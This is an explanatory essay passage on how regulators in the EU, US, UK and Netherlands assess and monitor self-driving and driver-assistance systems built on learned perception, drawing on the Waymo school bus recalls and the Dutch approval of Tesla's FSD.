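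Waymo's school bus violations continued after the company announced an update and then a recall, so Koopman no longer trusts its validation to keep even known problems out of its cars. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that Waymo's process did not eliminate the violations. This may be because the recall's explanation was wrong or covered only some of the incidents, or because remote workers made mistakes. Seeing more of a network's inner workings would help with the first two possibilities only if the cause lay in a network.

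A lasting repair seems to require an explanation of the cause that correctly predicts failures. To test a proposed cause, engineers use it to predict which recordings in an unused set contain the failure before they look at the outcomes. If they identify 48 of 50 failures with few false alarms, they can base a repair on that cause and know roughly which other situations to check. If they identify only 25, the other half have some other cause. An explanation based on how components behave may pass this test when the fault lies in their interaction. When the fault lies within a perception network, engineers may never find an explanation that passes. They are then left with a measured failure rate and a rule or guard that limits the harm.

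In the meantime, the operator can keep the machine out of situations it handles badly. Waymo has done this for other faults, according to NHTSA. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and kept working on a final remedy. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Austin ISD asked Waymo to take the same approach to school buses by keeping its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept driving.

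## What regulators must see before and after approval

A regulator can refuse to approve a machine, restrict where it runs or take it out of service, so it has to decide what evidence to require from developers. The main dispute is whether developers should have to explain how the machine makes decisions, or whether limits on use, tests of behaviour and monitoring in service are enough.

The argument for requiring an explanation of a system's behavior is that some situations go untested. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025) count opacity and unpredictability among the features that make AI different from traditional vehicle technology. Knowing why a car stops for pedestrians lets an assessor work out which pedestrians it might miss, while only watching it stop 1,000 times does not. For this reason, aviation regulators and standards bodies exclude learned components from the most critical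 functions for now.

The case against requiring an explanation of learned perception is strong. Regulators already approve medicines on the results of trials even when nobody fully understands how the medicines work. The requirement would also keep every self-driving car that depends on learned perception off the road, including cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But unlike a medicine's formula, which stays the same after the trial, a car's software may change every few weeks.

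### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. A national authority assesses one design, and the manufacturer may then build copies of it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities should assess vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves.

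The manufacturer starts by stating the operational design domain. For a shuttle bus, this might be one route between a station and a hospital, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h. Everything the authority assesses afterwards relates to these conditions, so a narrow domain makes its job much easier because it doesn't have to decide, for example, whether the shuttle could cope with a motorway.

The manufacturer then selects three kinds of scenarios. Nominal scenarios are ordinary foreseeable situations, such as a cyclist overtaking the shuttle. Critical scenarios include very rare events and conditions that expose weaknesses in the design, such as low sun dazzling a camera. In failure scenarios, a component breaks and the vehicle may have to bring itself to a safe stop. The regulation counts a missed detection as a hazard even if nothing has broken. This matters for learned perception because a network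 can miss a pedestrian while working as its developers built it.

To pass, the vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose human-driven minibuses on the hospital route injure ten people a year. A shuttle that prevents eight of those injuries but causes three of a new kind would injure five people a year, so its risk would not be "unreasonable" under this definition, even if nobody could explain the three new injuries.

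An annex gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about four and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day. Approval therefore has to rest partly on simulation, and the regulation includes criteria for deciding whether an authority can trust a manufacturer's simulation tools.

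The authority also audits the manufacturer, assessing its safety management system (its procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents) and checking whether the safety concept covers the relevant scenarios. The manufacturer supplies an outline of the software architecture, which can be a block diagram, and describes how it determined the system's logic. It could truthfully say that it trained a neural network on recorded drives, which wouldn't tell an assessor why the shuttle brakes. An assessor can ask for more, but the approval doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

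Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer collects data on its safety and reports to the authority. The rules also bar remote staff from driving the vehicle, though they may confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while it is standing still. This restriction would not have prevented the error in Austin, where a remote worker gave a stationary Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

The regulation originally applied only to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of one type a year. *EU ADS Type Approval* (kvynlim, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment began to lift this limit for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, but not for robotaxis. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, assumes that future rules for unlimited production will still cover specific uses in limited surroundings, not general traffic on every road. Type approval also doesn't determine where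 a vehicle may run, because each country can still regulate traffic and local transport services. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* describes the national rules as a patchwork.

### Public roads as a laboratory

Eriksson argues that these rules assess how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work, and that they remove the boundary between testing and use. The authority lets the vehicle onto the road without resolving the uncertainty during type approval, then watches what happens and adjusts both the technology and the rules. In Eriksson's view, this makes the public subjects in an experiment that keeps expanding.

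No laboratory can reproduce public roads. Suppose a dangerous interaction with other road users occurs about once every 500,000 kilometres. An authority whose test drivers cover 10,000 kilometres has about a 2 per cent chance of encountering it, but a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 100 kilometres a day, will encounter it about every three days.

Eriksson's description of deployment as an experiment still seems right. Unlike people in a medical trial, who consent and can leave, pedestrians cannot opt out of meeting a robotaxi. The National Academies suggest that developers who want to use machine learning in safety-critical systems should face something like the review boards for research on human subjects. Such a board approves a plan before the experiment starts and reviews it as the work proceeds. For a robotaxi service, the plan could state how many vehicles will run, what the operator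 will measure and which results would halt the expansion. EU manufacturers must already report in-service data to authorities, but a review board would also have to decide whether the expected benefit justifies the risk to people who never agreed to it.

### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. The National Academies note that NHTSA usually gets involved near the end of development, whereas the FAA works with aircraft developers from early on. Federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not whether software can drive. Some states, such as California, also require permits.

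NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects and order recalls. This lets developers release improvements quickly, and the agency can demand detailed internal data once it opens an investigation. But it normally acts only after something has gone wrong, and a recall doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed, as Waymo's school bus violations showed. The National Academies want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used.

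NHTSA is moving partway towards this. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It planned to seek public and industry comments first and finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA is also removing requirements written for human drivers. In June it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in driverless vehicles.

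Objective tests are fair to manufacturers and easy to enforce, but a developer can train a network on the published test. If the test uses a yellow bus on a flat, dry road, a network could pass every time and still drive past a bus on a hill in the rain. Even 100 successes in a row only rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, and only for that test. NHTSA could vary the details and keep some of them secret, but that would reduce the certainty Morrison wants manufacturers to have.

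### UN rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

European countries, Britain, Japan and others base many of their vehicle rules on UN regulations. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, shows how precise a behavioural rule can be. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 10 metres per second, this is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. (The rule also requires the other vehicle's sideways movement to have been visible for a short time.) An inspector can test this without knowing anything about the software. But nobody has a formula like this for most of what happens on a city street.

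For wider use, UN experts have developed an approach that combines simulation, track tests, road tests, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. A UN working party based a draft global regulation for automated driving systems on this approach, and in January 2026 it sent the draft to the forum that adopts UN vehicle rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than matching the average driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.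 Many detailed requirements depend on further regulations, so the Act doesn't yet settle how much a developer must explain.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes in cities as well as on motorways. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over, and remains legally responsible. The system is therefore classed as driver assistance and doesn't fall under the rules for fully automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half.

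The approval relied partly on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Where the system didn't fit those rules, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety. Such an approval applies only in the country that grants it until the member states vote, although other countries can recognise it earlier.

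Electrek (2026) reports that the testing programme included over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the authority's own more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected the data, reviewed the statistical analysis and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it.

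The testing was substantial, but RDW has published neither the result of the comparison nor details of who drove the test cars. The choice of drivers matters because trained test drivers may supervise the software much more carefully than owners do after months of uneventful trips. In April, RDW described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, but in the later explanation it called the system "at least as safe".

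RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since approval "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. The distance is too short to show much about deaths. At the US rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 0.15 fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres, so they would have an 86 per cent chance of having none. If the system tripled that rate, the chance of having none would still be 64 per cent.

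### What stayed secret and what critics objected to

*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, Reuters, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator, RDW, refused to tell the public how it had measured safety because this would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails showed that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also pushed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a bill of €365,000.

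Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW and other European regulators inflated US safety figures. RDW said it had not relied on those figures and denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval.

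Some secrecy is reasonable, since a competitor could learn from a description of the software's design. But RDW could publish crash rates, how often drivers had to intervene and how it chose its test routes without revealing how the network works. Waymo already publishes its crash rates. The main reason outsiders can't judge this approval is that Tesla and RDW have withheld the evidence, and a network that was easier to interpret would not change that.

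The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road safety organisation, urged ministers in June not to recognise the approval yet. In its letter, ETSC (2026) asked for independent public evidence that the system improves safety and adds no new risks. It argued that research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also pointed out that US authorities were investigating the American version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras were degraded, and that Dutch drivers had filmed the European version crossing solid lines. RDW says the two versions use different software and are not comparable. That is a fair reason not to assume the US findings apply in Europe, but outsiders can't check whether the European version has the same faults.

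ETSC's most important objection is that drivers pay less attention as a system improves. The letter cites an NTSB finding that linked this kind of overreliance to two fatal crashes. Driver monitoring may reduce the problem, but test runs can't show how attentive owners will be after six months. Understanding the driving network doesn't help either, because the risk comes from the combination of software and driver.

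ETSC also objects to the procedure. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the member states authorise the exemption, the Commission must immediately start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing changes to UN Regulation 171. A closed meeting about one company's product could therefore decide policy for the whole industry. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* proposes an EU road safety agency that would collect data, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings.

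By early December 2026 the EU member states had still not voted on Tesla's driver-assistance system. Their committee discussed it in May. The committee's October agenda allowed only 25 minutes for further discussion (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*). Germany's transport minister then backed rapid approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). In late November Prior (2026) counted 12 of the 27 member states in favour. Approval needs 15 member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

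### Changes after approval

The Tesla system that the committee votes on will differ from the one RDW approved in April. The original could exceed speed limits by up to 50 per cent, and ETSC noted in June that Sweden might oppose recognition because of how the system handled limits. In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the margin is now 10 per cent. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the braking distance from maximum speed falls from 31 metres to 17.

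Under EU and UN rules, manufacturers give approved software an identification number and must have a system for managing updates. If an update would affect anything the approval covers, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update. An authority can easily assess a change to a speed cap by reading the new limit and testing it. But retraining a network can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, so the manufacturer can't safely assume that any of the old evidence still applies. A cautious authority would want the full set of scenarios run again, plus new ones.

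US carmakers can update their software without prior permission because their vehicles don't need regulatory approval before sale. If an update corrects a safety defect, they must report it as a recall.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed procedure for learned components. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes go through the usual process.

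A carmaker could use a similar plan for a pedestrian detector. It might propose retraining the network every three months on new night images, while keeping the same cameras and type of network. An update would qualify only if the detector missed no more pedestrians than before in any listed group, such as children or wheelchair users, and passed every earlier test scenario. Adding a new camera would need separate approval.

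This approach suits opaque components because nobody has to explain the new weights, but it depends on the tests. If a harmful update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and the developer tests 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The regulator would need to limit the number of attempts or have an independent body hold fresh test data. Medical devices also often advise a doctor who can question the result, while a car may act within a fraction of a second.

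### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including data controls, record keeping, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, these requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

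The Act applies these duties to cars and aircraft only indirectly, by telling the Commission to take them into account when it writes rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. That is why EASA is drafting its own AI specifications. The date therefore doesn't by itself create a deadline for carmakers to explain their networks. As adopted in 2024, the Act did apply directly to machinery, including many industrial robots, so a factory robot could face transparency duties that a robotaxi does not.

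### What an outside assessor can inspect

The regimes differ in how much evidence an assessor receives and when:

| Regime | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| EU, fully automated vehicles | Software outline, safety concept, scenarios, validation results, audit of the manufacturer, the authority's own tests | Manufacturer's reports on safety in service |
| EU, Tesla's exemption | Tesla's data and analysis, RDW's own track and road tests | Monthly reports to RDW |
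| US federal rules for road vehicles | No approval file | Crash reports, and internal data that NHTSA demands in an investigation |
| EU aviation, up to level C | Requirements, training data, training records, tests of the trained and installed network | Results of monitoring in operation |
| US medical devices with a change plan | Evidence for the device and the plan for future changes | Records showing that updates followed the plan |

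An assessor often sees far more than the public does. In one NHTSA investigation, Tesla asked the agency to keep confidential its explanations of how the system works in reduced visibility and its analysis of how effective the system is. Outside researchers could not read the material that federal investigators had.

Aviation assessors come closest to seeing how a learned component acquired its behavior, because they can review its data and training. None of these regimes requires an explanation of what every part of a network does, and nobody could supply one for a large perception network. Assessors would learn little from the weights alone. They would learn more by running the exact software in a simulator on scenes they choose, including edited scenes like those engineers use to find the cause of a failure. Developers can provide this access now, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary,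 and assessors could repeat the same tests after every update.
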